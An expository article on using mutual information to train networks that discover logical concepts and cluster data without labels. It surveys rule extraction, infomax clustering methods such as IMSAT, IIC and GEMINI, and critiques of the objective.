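# Unsupervised discovery of logical concepts in neural networks by mutual information

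## Concepts, logical formulas and mutual information

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the total. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs suit some objective. The finished network may classify images or DNA sequences very well, but a person can learn almost nothing from its weights about why it put an image in one class rather than another. One way to explain such groupings is to start from properties that people already have names for, such as "even" or "has a beak", and train a network to sort examples into groups that nobody chose in advance. Each group is then described by a logical formula over those names. The training criterion is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

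### Concepts

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1. The number is 0 if a property is absent, 1 if it is present, and in between if it is present to some degree. The usual examples are textures, shapes and parts of objects. Wheels in a photograph, for instance, help to explain why a network classified it as a vehicle. The definition doesn't require a concept to match anything people have a word for, so a function that returns 1 for an arbitrary half of all photographs also qualifies.

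Many explanation methods for image classifiers mark the pixels that most affected the output. If they highlight an animal's head, the reader still has to guess whether the ears, the muzzle or the background behind them mattered. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) adds that ranking concepts by importance doesn't show how the network combines them. It illustrates a logical explanation with the formula "wolf if and only if snow and tree", which would lead a reader to suspect that the wolf photographs in the training data all had the same kind of background. Individual weights are even harder to interpret than pixels. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991), Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from a network that recognised promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network had about 3,000 weighted links, too many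 for a reader to understand one by one.

### Three spaces and twelve predicates

*A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2020) describes images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by twelve properties: Zero to Nine, Even and Odd. The system passes each image through three spaces.

The input space holds the images themselves, as lists of pixel values. A first network, the concept classifier f, turns an image into twelve scores between 0 and 1. For a clearly written seven the scores for Seven and Odd should be close to 1 and the other ten close to 0. All possible lists of twelve such scores make up the concept space. A second network, the rule network ψ, takes the twelve scores as its input and has no access to the pixels. Each of its output units stands for one rule, and the possible lists of their values make up the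 rule space. A rule holds for an image when its unit is near 1, and the images on which the unit is active form the support of the rule. (The 2020 paper has the sign the other way round, with 0 for a rule that holds; the 2021 paper uses 1.)

A rule network can find regularities here because few combinations of concepts occur. Twelve true-or-false properties allow 4,096 combinations, but with a perfect concept classifier only ten occur, one for each digit. Seven never occurs with Even, Even never occurs with Odd, and exactly one of the ten digit properties is true for each image. ψ can only detect regularities of this kind. It cannot learn anything about loops or strokes, because no score describes them.

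### From scores to formulas

Logical statements are true or false, so a score such as 0.94 has to be converted to one or the other. Thresholding does this by counting scores above a cut-off, commonly 0.5, as true and the rest as false. A thresholded concept is a predicate, such as Odd(x), which is either true or false of the example x. Suppose an image scores 0.94 for Seven, 0.21 for One, 0.97 for Odd and less than 0.1 for everything else. After thresholding, Seven and Odd are true of the image and the other ten predicates are false. Thresholding loses information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become true.

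Connectives build formulas out of predicates. "Not A" (¬A) is true exactly when A is false. "A and B" (A ∧ B) is true when both are true, and "A or B" (A ∨ B) is true when one or both are. "If A then B" (A → B) is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". For example, "if Nine then Odd" is true of an image of a four, because a four is not a nine. "A if and only if B" is true when A and B are both true or both false.

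Any rule that depends only on which predicates are true has an equivalent in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and" clauses. The recipe is mechanical. List every combination of truth values in a table, keep the rows in which the rule holds, write each of those rows as an "and" clause, and join the clauses with "or". For the rule "exactly one of Even and Odd" the table has four rows, of which two survive:

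(Even ∧ ¬Odd) ∨ (¬Even ∧ Odd)

The table doubles in length with each added predicate, so a formula over all twelve could draw on 4,096 rows. Formulas are therefore readable only if they use few predicates.

Formulas made only of such statements and connectives belong to propositional logic. First-order logic is richer: it has variables that stand for objects, the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists", and relations that hold between one object and another. The papers of 2020 and 2021 call their formulas first-order, and in form they are. But the route to them, as Ciravegna and colleagues set it out in 2021, is to extract a propositional formula, treat each name in it as a predicate of x, and put a single "for all" in front. "If Nine then Odd" becomes

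∀x: Nine(x) → Odd(x)

When the rule network has learned without labels, the quantifier covers only the support of the rule, meaning that the formula is true for every example on which this unit is active. Such a formula has one variable and one quantifier, so anyone can check it by taking examples one at a time. Formulas of this kind cannot express "for every digit except nine there is another that is larger by one", because that statement relates two objects. They are in substance propositional formulas about a single example, but the "for all" adds a claim about examples that nobody has collected yet. The authors assume that a formula extracted from a sample also holds in the rest of the concept space, but the extraction does not prove it.

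### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a quantity. If Y takes the value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and for a given number of outcomes entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The physicist Ralph Linsker, whose work on perceptual networks comes up again below, glossed it as the average information that a message conveys to someone who already knows the other one (Linsker, in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

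I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a digit is drawn at random, with all ten equally likely. Five of the ten are even, so the entropy of its parity is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The digit determines its parity, so the conditional entropy of parity given the digit is 0. The mutual information between digit and parity is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The calculation gives the same answer in the other direction. The digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Learning its parity leaves five equally likely candidates, with an entropy of log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, and the difference is again 1 bit.

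Most pairs of quantities fall between the extremes. Suppose someone learns only whether the digit is a nine. The answer is usually no, which leaves five even and four odd digits, and 0.99 bits of uncertainty about parity. A yes leaves no uncertainty. The average over both answers is 0.89 bits, so learning whether the digit is a nine provides only about 0.11 bits of information about parity.

These sums do not depend on what the values are called. Swapping "even" and "odd" throughout still gives 1 bit. Mutual information can therefore serve as a training objective without labels, because the network's own outputs on a set of examples are enough to estimate it.

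### What has labels and what has none

In supervised learning, every training example comes with a desired output, and training reduces the difference between the desired and actual outputs. In unsupervised learning there is no desired output, and Linsker described the weights as developing under the influence of the input statistics alone. Self-supervised learning also does without human labels, but it derives a training signal from the data. An early example is a procedure that Becker and Hinton published in 1992, in which two networks in effect supply each other's targets. According to Urbanczik's *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization*, the networks receive different but statistically dependent inputs, and training maximises the mutual information between their outputs.

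The 2020 system combines supervised and unsupervised learning. People labelled at least some of the images for the concept classifier, marking which ones show a seven and which are odd. The rule network learns without labels how the twelve concepts go together, though people supplied the concepts and their names. The 2021 paper uses the same digits to show the difference between learning with and without labels. In "interpretable classification", a network learns from labelled examples to predict Even and Odd from the ten digit scores. In "interpretable clustering", it receives all twelve scores and groups the images without labels.

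Discovering the concepts themselves is a harder task. Kůr and colleagues use "concept discovery" only for methods that build concepts from a trained model's internal activity without annotations, leaving people to inspect and name the results. In concept detection, by contrast, a user already has a concept in mind and supplies labelled examples to look for it inside the model. How hard it is to discover a concept such as parity depends on the inputs. A three looks more like an eight than a one, and its shape doesn't show that it is odd, so a method given only pixels would be unlikely to group threes with ones. The rule network avoids this problem because Odd is already one of its inputs.

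### Two older lines of work

In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from trained networks. They date the first method to 1988 and describe a surge of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival as interest in interpretability returned.

The simplest methods worked one unit at a time, on the assumption that a trained unit's output is always near 1 or near 0, so the unit behaves like a true-or-false rule. They looked for sets of incoming links whose combined weights switch the unit on regardless of the other inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe a search that tries single links, then pairs, then larger sets, and drops every rule that a shorter one already covers. The number of sets doubles with each added link,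 so a unit with thirty links has more than a billion. Even with shortcuts, their version produced about 300 rules for each of two problems in molecular biology.

Towell and Shavlik's method grouped links of similar weight, gave every link in a group the average weight, discarded groups that never changed the outcome, and wrote what was left as rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". In one small example, the rule "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A" replaced four separate ones. In the 1991 experiments, such rules did at least as well on unseen DNA sequences as the networks they came from, perhaps because the simplification reduced overfitting to accidents in the training data. However, Towell and Shavlik built their networks from existing biological rules, so the units had meanings before training began, and they conceded that the method would not work on networks with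 an arbitrary starting configuration.

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree by querying a network and using its outputs, without examining its internals. They reported fidelity, the share of test examples on which the tree and the network agree, separately from accuracy. On heart disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. Across four data sets, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a rule can be correct about patients and still misdescribe the network. A survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, had already named the two approaches, calling methods that go unit by unit "decompositional", those that treat the network as a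 black box "pedagogical", and mixtures "eclectic".

The other line of work concerned learning. In the late 1980s Linsker proposed that each layer of a perceptual network should develop so that its output preserves as much information as possible about its input, given the noise and the limits on its connections. He called this the infomax principle and used it to explain how cells that respond to the orientation of a bar could arise without supervision. Bridle, Heading and MacKay, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, applied the idea to a network designed for supervised classification, training it on unlabelled data by maximising the mutual information between input and class. Their paper and Towell and Shavlik's 1991 paper appeared in the same conference proceedings, but neither cites the other.

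The two lines of work met in Siena. Melacci and Gori had developed a clustering method based on information-theoretic principles in *Unsupervised Learning by Minimal Entropy Encoding* (2012), and both also co-wrote the 2020 paper. In that paper, Ciravegna and colleagues maximised mutual information using concept scores instead of raw inputs, then interpreted the resulting network neuron by neuron, referring explicitly to the rule extraction of the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik had known that a given unit stood for "promoter" before they extracted any rules from it. When a rule unit is trained without labels, nobody has chosen what it stands for, so its meaning has to be read from the extracted formula.

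## How maximising mutual information sorts examples into groups

A network that sorts examples without labels needs one output unit for each group it may use, and someone fixes the number of units, m, before training. For an example x the network computes m totals, a₁(x) to a_m(x), which can be of any size. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k(x) = exp(a_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(a_j(x))

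The output p_k(x) is the probability that x belongs to group k. With two units, an output of (0.9, 0.1) puts x in the first group with 90% probability. Training adjusts the weights to raise the mutual information between the example X and its group Y.

### The objective and its two terms

Both parts of the mutual information, H(Y) and H(Y|X), follow from the outputs. Over N training examples, the average output of unit k is

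p̄_k = (1/N) Σ_i p_k(x_i)

This is the probability that an example drawn at random lands in group k, so H(Y) is the entropy of the average output. For someone who knows x, the remaining uncertainty about its group is the entropy of the output for x, so H(Y|X) is the average of those entropies. The objective is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = −Σ_k p̄_k log₂ p̄_k + (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k p_k(x_i) log₂ p_k(x_i)

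Bridle and colleagues derived this expression in 1991 and called its two halves "fairness" and "firmness". Fairness is greatest, at log₂ m bits, when all units have the same average output, which spreads the examples over all the groups. Firmness is greatest when every example has one output at 1 and the rest at 0, which makes each assignment decisive. Either is trivial to achieve alone, as four examples and two units are enough to show:

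| First unit's output for the four examples | Entropy of the average output | Average entropy of the outputs | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

A network's outputs carry no information about the examples if it always answers 0.5, which is perfectly fair, or if it puts every example in one group, which is perfectly firm. In the fourth row the average output is (0.75, 0.25), with an entropy of −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.811 bits. In the last row the groups are even, so the average output has an entropy of 1 bit, but each output of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits. Here, a little doubt about every example therefore reduces the mutual information more than an uneven split does.

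Training raises the objective in small steps along its gradient. In *Kernelized Infomax Clustering* (2005), Agakov and Barber wrote this gradient in a form that compares each example's output with the average output. If we consider one example alone, a step raises a_k(x) if log(p_k(x)/p̄_k) is larger than Σ_c p_c(x) log(p_c(x)/p̄_c), and lowers it otherwise. Suppose an example leans 60:40 towards the first of two units. If both units have an average output of 0.5, the step strengthens the lean. If the first unit's average is already 0.7, the step moves the example towards the second, because 0.6 is below the first unit's average and 0.4 is above the second's average of 0.3. Repeated steps turn small leanings into firm assignments, unless the group an example leans towards is already too full.

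### Exact sums and biased batches

Mutual information is often hard to calculate for images, because the form H(X) − H(X|Y) requires the probability distribution of all possible images, which nobody knows. The form H(Y) − H(Y|X) needs only a sum over m groups and an average over the training examples. Agakov and Barber pointed out that this is feasible because the number of groups is usually small. It becomes infeasible when the output is a long code. In *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017) trained networks to produce codes of 32 true-or-false units, which have more than four billion possible values, so they had to leave out interactions among three or more units.

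A second difficulty is that p̄ depends on the whole training set. Bridle and colleagues went through the data twice for each update, once to find the average outputs and once to compute the gradient. Modern training uses small random batches instead. A batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average entropy of the outputs, because that is a plain average over examples, but a biased estimate of the entropy of the average output. For example, the balanced and certain grouping in the first row of the table has six possible batches of two. Four contain one example from each group and give 1 bit, while two contain a pair from the same group and give 0. The average over these batches is 0.67 bits, although the full set gives 1.

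Batches make the groups look less even, on average, than they are, because entropy is a concave function and Jensen's inequality applies. Hu and colleagues used the inequality to justify their batches, since group sizes that are even enough by the batch estimate are also even enough in the full set. With their batches of 250 and ten groups, the entropy estimate is only about 0.03 bits too low out of 3.32 when each example is assigned to one group with certainty. The error would be serious with a thousand groups, because a batch of 250 such assignments can fill at most 250 groups, which limits its entropy to 7.97 bits, against a true maximum of 9.97.

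### Keeping similar examples together

The formula doesn't depend on which examples share a group. In the first row of the table, any two of the four examples could be together and the score would still be 1 bit. Bridle and colleagues drew 30 points from a single round cloud, with no groups in it, and trained a network with ten units on them. The network divided the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. They warned that a sufficiently flexible network could reach the maximum with any implausible split, as long as the split was firm and even. Most later work adds something to keep similar examples together.

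Becker and Hinton's 1992 procedure maximised a different quantity, the mutual information between the outputs of two networks with related inputs. A grouping therefore scored well only if it could be detected in both inputs. Urbanczik later showed that, given enough data, such a procedure recognises the structure in a generic model of the inputs. Learning could be rather slow in a more restricted model with networks similar to single-layer classifiers.

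Agakov and Barber restricted the network instead. They made a point's probability of belonging to a group fall with its distance from the group's centre, so that neighbouring points tend to be grouped together. Bridle and colleagues' test network already had this form, but Agakov and Barber also learned the width of each group and used a kernel to learn which points count as near each other. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two points as if they lay in a space with many more dimensions. They tested the method on 70 points along a spiral. The standard method k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of several centres, grouped points from different turns of the spiral together. The kernel version typically divided the spiral into continuous stretches.

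In 2010 Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, kept the classifier general and subtracted a penalty for complexity:

I(X;Y) − λ Σ_k ‖w_k‖²

Here w_k is the list of weights for group k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On points that form three visible clusters, firmness alone tended to remove boundaries until groups disappeared, and mutual information alone broke the data into many fragments. With the penalty, the method found the three clusters. It started with 50 units, but only three still had members at the end, because a unit without members has weights near zero and adds almost no penalty. The user chooses λ instead of the number of groups, and a larger λ usually gives fewer groups. On 1,400 photographs of faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and T-shirts, the groups matched the true categories best at the settings that gave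 four groups.

Gomes and colleagues also showed how to avoid assuming that groups are equally large. H(Y) equals log₂ m minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the average output and an even distribution. Anyone who expects a three-to-one split can replace the even distribution with a three-to-one distribution. The expected proportions have to come from outside the unlabelled data.

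In 2012, Melacci and Gori arrived at a similar pair of terms in a method called minimal entropy encoding. It learns functions that give each input a code with as little entropy as possible, which corresponds to firmness. A soft constraint on the estimated entropy of the functions prevents the trivial solution and keeps them as different from one another as possible. The functions are smooth because the method searches for them in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where Melacci and Gori proved that every solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions. They also compared the method with maximum margin clustering, which looks for groups with a wide gap between them. Minimal entropy encoding works with more than two classes, which maximum margin clustering did not, and avoids its large number of constraints. Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to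 K-means and SVM*, later proved that the firmness term itself favours wide margins and disproved earlier claims that clustering of this kind is closely related to k-means.

For deep networks, a general penalty on weights turned out to be a poor safeguard. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a condition on the outputs: they should stay the same when the input changes slightly. Their method, IMSAT, computes an altered copy T(x) of each example and adds the penalty

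−Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(T(x))

averaged over the examples. The penalty is large when the network is sure of one group for x and gives that group a low probability for T(x). In the simplest version T adds a small random disturbance. In the better version, virtual adversarial training, T adds the small disturbance that changes the output most. If the output must not change within a short distance of any example, a boundary between groups cannot run through a crowded region, so boundaries move to the sparse regions between clusters.

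Researchers measure success against labels that were not used in training. They match the groups one-to-one with the true classes in whichever way gives the most agreement, then calculate the percentage of examples in the right class. A deep network with a weight penalty scored 58.5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The same network scored 89.6% with random disturbances and 98.4% with adversarial ones. On newsgroup posts, however, the adversarial version scored 31.1%, while a linear classifier with a weight penalty scored 50.9%.

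The alterations can also add knowledge about the subject. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 70.0% when Hu and colleagues added small shifts, rotations and stretches to the adversarial disturbances. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, because they had enlarged the data set with 20 copies of each drawing, distorted in the same way. But it shows that researchers can supply information about similarity without labelling any characters, by deciding that a slightly tilted character is still the same one.

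### Invariant Information Clustering

In 2019 Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi's *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* returned to Becker and Hinton's idea of two related inputs by building the alterations into the mutual information itself. The self-supervised method makes a second view x′ of each image x by rescaling it, rotating it, flipping it or changing its colours, and passes both through the same network. The network is trained to maximise the mutual information between the two group assignments, with no separate smoothness penalty.

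The calculation starts from a table with one row and one column for each group. The entry in row c and column d is the probability that the first view lands in group c and the second in group d, averaged over n images:

P_cd = (1/n) Σ_i p_c(x_i) p_d(x_i′)

The order of the two views has no meaning, so the method averages this matrix with its mirror image. The row sums P_c and column sums P_d are the overall shares of the groups, and the objective is

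I = Σ_c Σ_d P_cd log₂ (P_cd / (P_c P_d))

The scores here are in bits, while Ji and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. Suppose there are two equally large groups. If the network is certain and both views of every image land in the same group, the matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, which gives a score of 1 bit. If the two views land in different groups for one image in ten, the diagonal entries are 0.45, the others are 0.05, and the score drops to 0.531. If the two assignments are unrelated, all four entries are 0.25 and the score is 0. Uncertain outputs lower this score more than they lowered the earlier one. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 for both views of every image, the diagonal entries are 0.41, the others are 0.09, and the score is 0.320, compared with 0.531 in the earlier table.

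Putting all images in one group scores 0, since the entropy of the assignments is then 0. Keeping the number of groups small also matters, because with no limit on the output, a network could score best by passing on everything about the image, including details that appear in only one view. A choice among ten groups can convey little more than what the views have in common.

Ji and colleagues also gave the network a second set of outputs with more groups than there are classes. This auxiliary over-clustering head shares all its earlier layers with the main head, and the two train in alternate passes through the data. It helps with datasets such as STL10, which has 13,000 images from ten known classes and another 100,000 that include unrelated objects. The main head trains only on the images from the ten classes, while the auxiliary head trains on everything, so the shared layers benefit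 from the larger set. Only the main head is used after training. Removing the auxiliary head lowered accuracy on STL10 from 59.6% to 43.8%, the largest drop among the changes they tried.

The results on colour photographs were the best of their time, but the classification was still far from reliable. CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR100-20 has a hundred classes merged into twenty.

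| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100-20 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 57.2 | 22.9 | 13.0 | 19.2 |
| Best earlier method | 99.2 | 52.2 | 23.8 | 53.0 |
| Invariant Information Clustering, head with the best objective | 99.2 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 59.6 |
| The same, average of five heads | 98.4 | 57.6 | 25.5 | 59.8 |

The five main heads differed only in their random starting weights, but their accuracy on CIFAR10 had a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the head with the best objective value requires no labels, and on CIFAR10 this head was more accurate than average. Ji and colleagues also applied the method to single pixels, adding pairs of neighbouring patches from the same image. It separated sky, ground and plants with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for the best earlier method.

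Peng, Desrosiers and Pedersoli (2019), in *Transformation-based Regularization for Information-based Deep Clustering*, compared maximising the mutual information between input and group with maximising it between two views, using the same networks without extra heads. With raw images and no smoothness penalty, the input-to-group objective gave 42.6% on MNIST and 16.6% on CIFAR10, while the two-view objective gave 97.9% and 31.9%. Adding the adversarial penalty raised the input-to-group objective to 97.7% on MNIST but only to 18.4% on CIFAR10, and raised the two-view objective to 37.5% on CIFAR10. The authors think the two-view objective does better because the transformations carry prior knowledge about images. Strong transformations can mislead, since a cropped 9 may look like a 0. Such crops did little harm in the two-view objective, which only requires that one assignment be predictable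 from the other. When the crops were used in a smoothness penalty on the input-to-group objective, which requires the same output for both images, the result was 43.8% on MNIST, with very large variation between runs.

### Label-free image clustering in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy has risen a great deal since then. Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, reported 99.3% on CIFAR10, 99.6% on STL10, 74.2% on the twenty merged classes of CIFAR100 and 88.1% on all hundred. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their method reached 70.4% and was the first to pass 70% without human supervision. They leave out systems that start from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, because captions are a form of supervision.

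Their method no longer learns visual features from the images it has to sort. It takes them from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without labels, and keeps that network unchanged. Fifty small classifiers then learn to assign an image and its near neighbours to the same group, using a loss function based on pointwise mutual information, whose average is mutual information. A neighbouring image thus replaces the altered view. A further step spreads the images more evenly across the groups, as the fairness term did in 1991. Finally, the method looks for the single grouping that shares the most normalised mutual information with all fifty classifiers' groupings, and trains a final classifier on it.

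Much of the progress comes from the features. When Peng and colleagues gave their version of IMSAT features from a network trained on ImageNet with labels, its accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 18.4% to 75.5%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports 81.8% on the same images for plain k-means, on DINOv2 features compressed to 20 dimensions. That is 20 points higher than the 61.7% of Invariant Information Clustering, even though k-means is much older than deep learning. The objective still contributes, since Baydar and Akbas reached 99.3%, though they also used a larger version of DINOv2.

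Those top results depend on knowing the number of classes in advance. Bacry, Devaux and Jardin (2026) object in *CAESAR* that in real applications finding this number is often part of the problem. Their method, which has no mutual information objective, takes fixed features from a large pretrained model and trains a small network to pull together points that are among each other's nearest neighbours and push other points apart. It then links every point to its closest neighbour, merges the linked groups step by step, and keeps the stage at which the groups are most compact and best separated. It did better than every other method in the comparison on news texts, and was competitive on images, even against methods that received the true number. *Converge to Surprise (2026)* uses neither the number of classes nor pretrained features. It reaches 97.9% on MNIST and 93.4% on USPS, another set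 of digits, but 64.1% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

The remaining errors depend partly on how people define the classes. In one experiment, Baydar and Akbas replaced the nearest neighbours with images that had the same label, and changed nothing else. This made almost no difference on CIFAR10, but it raised accuracy on the twenty merged classes from 70.6% to 97.1%. One of those classes is "outdoor scenes", which contains clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. Pictures of clouds and of forests are rarely near neighbours, so a method that groups images by visual similarity is unlikely to put them together.

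## What the objective leaves undetermined

There are 126 ways to split the ten digits into two groups of five. If all ten digits are equally common and a network assigns every image with certainty, each of these splits has a mutual information of exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. They include odd against even, 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and {0, 2, 3, 7, 9} against the rest, which matches no named concept. Another 210 splits, into groups of four and six, have 0.97 bits. About two thirds of all two-way splits are therefore at or near the maximum.

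Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalised Mutual Information* that, for any data and any number of groups, every partition into equally large groups reaches the maximum score once the assignments are certain, regardless of which examples share a group. Something other than the score must therefore determine which partition the network learns. This can be the form of the network, a limit on its connections, a smoothness penalty, or a set of alterations to the input that must not change the output.

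For a rule network, a limit on connections can be enough to determine the grouping. The network's twelve inputs include Even and Odd. With perfect concept scores, a unit that reads only one input reaches 1 bit with Even or Odd, and 0.47 bits with any single digit. A unit that reads two inputs cannot split the ten digits five-five in any other way. With three inputs, a unit can compute "(Even and not Zero) or One", which also scores 1 bit but has no particular meaning. A limit of one or two inputs therefore singles out parity, which the rule network did recover in its test on digits. A smoothness penalty on pixels would instead favour groups of similar shapes.

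### Equal groups and rare concepts

When every assignment is certain, H(Y|X) is 0 and the mutual information depends only on the sizes of the groups. A unit that perfectly detects a property found in 1% of examples scores 0.08 bits, while a unit that selects an arbitrary half scores 1 bit. Training on mutual information alone would therefore add unrelated examples to the small group until the two groups were the same size. With many groups, it would also split common concepts across several groups.

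Uncertainty near a boundary can offset the objective's preference for equal groups. If two clusters hold one third and two thirds of the examples, separating them scores 0.918 bits, so moving the boundary into the larger cluster to equalise the groups gains at most 0.082 bits. But if the network's output changes gradually, some examples near the new boundary will have outputs of about 0.5, each with an entropy of 1 bit. Once these make up more than 8.2% of the data, the natural split scores higher. A smooth network can therefore find moderately unequal clusters. For a cluster with 1% of the examples, the threshold rises to 92%, so smoothness alone is unlikely to make the objective favour the natural split. Gomes and colleagues' remedy is to replace the even distribution with the expected proportions, but this requires already knowing how rare the concept is.

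### The case against mutual information as a definition of clusters

In *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering*, Ver Steeg, Galstyan and colleagues (2013) argue that clustering by mutual information is "fundamentally flawed". They start from a histogram whose bars form two blocks with a gap between them, where anyone would split the data. But entropy depends only on the heights of the bars, so rearranging them to close the gap changes no information-theoretic quantity, and no criterion made only of such quantities can find the gap. Narrower bars don't help, so the problem remains in the limit of a continuous distribution. They write that "even slightly unbalanced clusters will not be found", because when the two blocks have unequal weight, the split that maximizes mutual information cuts through the heavier one.

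Published methods had still worked because they estimated entropies from the distances between neighbouring data points, which makes points close to a boundary count as uncertain. A boundary in an empty gap has few points near it, so with little data the natural split gets the higher estimate of mutual information. As the data grow, the share of points near any boundary shrinks, and the equal split eventually gets the higher estimate. In an example where one cluster had twice as many points as the other, more data led to a worse grouping. Ver Steeg and colleagues add that earlier tests had used small and nearly balanced data sets, where this fault did not show.

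The alternative keeps the uncertainty near boundaries and measures it. For each point, it compares the distance to the nearest neighbours within the point's own group with the distance to the nearest neighbours overall. If the two are equal, the point contributes nothing. The measure averages this comparison over random subsamples of the data, so that the uncertainty doesn't vanish as the data grow, and divides the average by the entropy of the groups. On artificial data with a cluster inside a ring, it converged to the correct boundary, while mutual information converged to an equal split. Compared with a mutual information method on three standard data sets, it did slightly better on wines, slightly worse on irises and clearly worse on types of glass.

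The objection applies to methods that use mutual information alone. Ver Steeg and colleagues concede that adding a measure of similarity avoids it, though they regard this as a loss of generality. The neural methods add such information through weight penalties, perturbations and altered views of the data. The measure Ver Steeg and colleagues propose also requires a distance, because it depends on nearest neighbours. The dispute is therefore mainly about where to introduce a notion of nearness.

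### Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, put it into the objective. Mutual information can be written as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of examples within a group and the distribution of all examples:

I(X;Y) = Σ_y p(y) D_KL(p(x|y) ‖ p(x))

The fault has been attributed to the divergence, which compares two probabilities at the same point x and ignores how far apart different points are. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, grouping {0, 1} against {10, 11} gives 1 bit of mutual information, and so does grouping {0, 10} against {1, 11}.

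Their generalised mutual information, GEMINI, replaces the divergence with another distance D. The "one-vs-all" form compares each group with the whole data set, and the "one-vs-one" form compares randomly drawn pairs of groups. Two choices of D take account of position. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance, under a measure the user chooses, that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two groups' averages after a kernel maps the points into another space. Wasserstein with ordinary distance and MMD with a linear kernel both give 10 for the natural grouping of the four points and 1 for the other. Ohl and colleagues also tried total variation and the squared Hellinger distance, which have convenient upper limits but ignore position, as the original does.

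On 100 points from three round clusters, with each point's label probabilities free to vary separately, mutual information scattered the three labels over the plane, while MMD recovered the clusters. On two interlocking crescents, a small neural network trained with the Wasserstein distance found the crescents and one trained on mutual information did not. This success depended on how the distance between points was measured. Ohl and colleagues counted steps from neighbour to neighbour, and note that straight-line distance would have led to much the same wrong answer as mutual information. In a test with extreme outliers, plain mutual information did as well as its replacements. Its adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a grouping unrelated to the true classes and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.939, against 0.938 for total variation, the best of the replacements, and at most 0.922 for MMD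 and the Wasserstein distance.

The image tests used the same index, with no altered views and no smoothness penalty:

| Images, network and source of distances | Mutual information | MMD, one-vs-all | Wasserstein, one-vs-all | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network, pixels | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.471 | 0.367 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network, pixels | 0.138 | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.367 |
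| CIFAR10, small convolutional network, pixels | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR10, small convolutional network, SimCLR features | – | 0.157 | 0.079 | 0.147 |

On MNIST, changing the network more than halved the score for mutual information but hardly affected the other two methods, which suggests that the solution under the plain objective depended mostly on the network. On CIFAR10, pixel distances were of little use to any method. Scores rose when the distances came from SimCLR, a self-supervised network trained on altered views of images, but k-means on the same features did nearly as well, so most of the useful geometry came from the self-supervised training.

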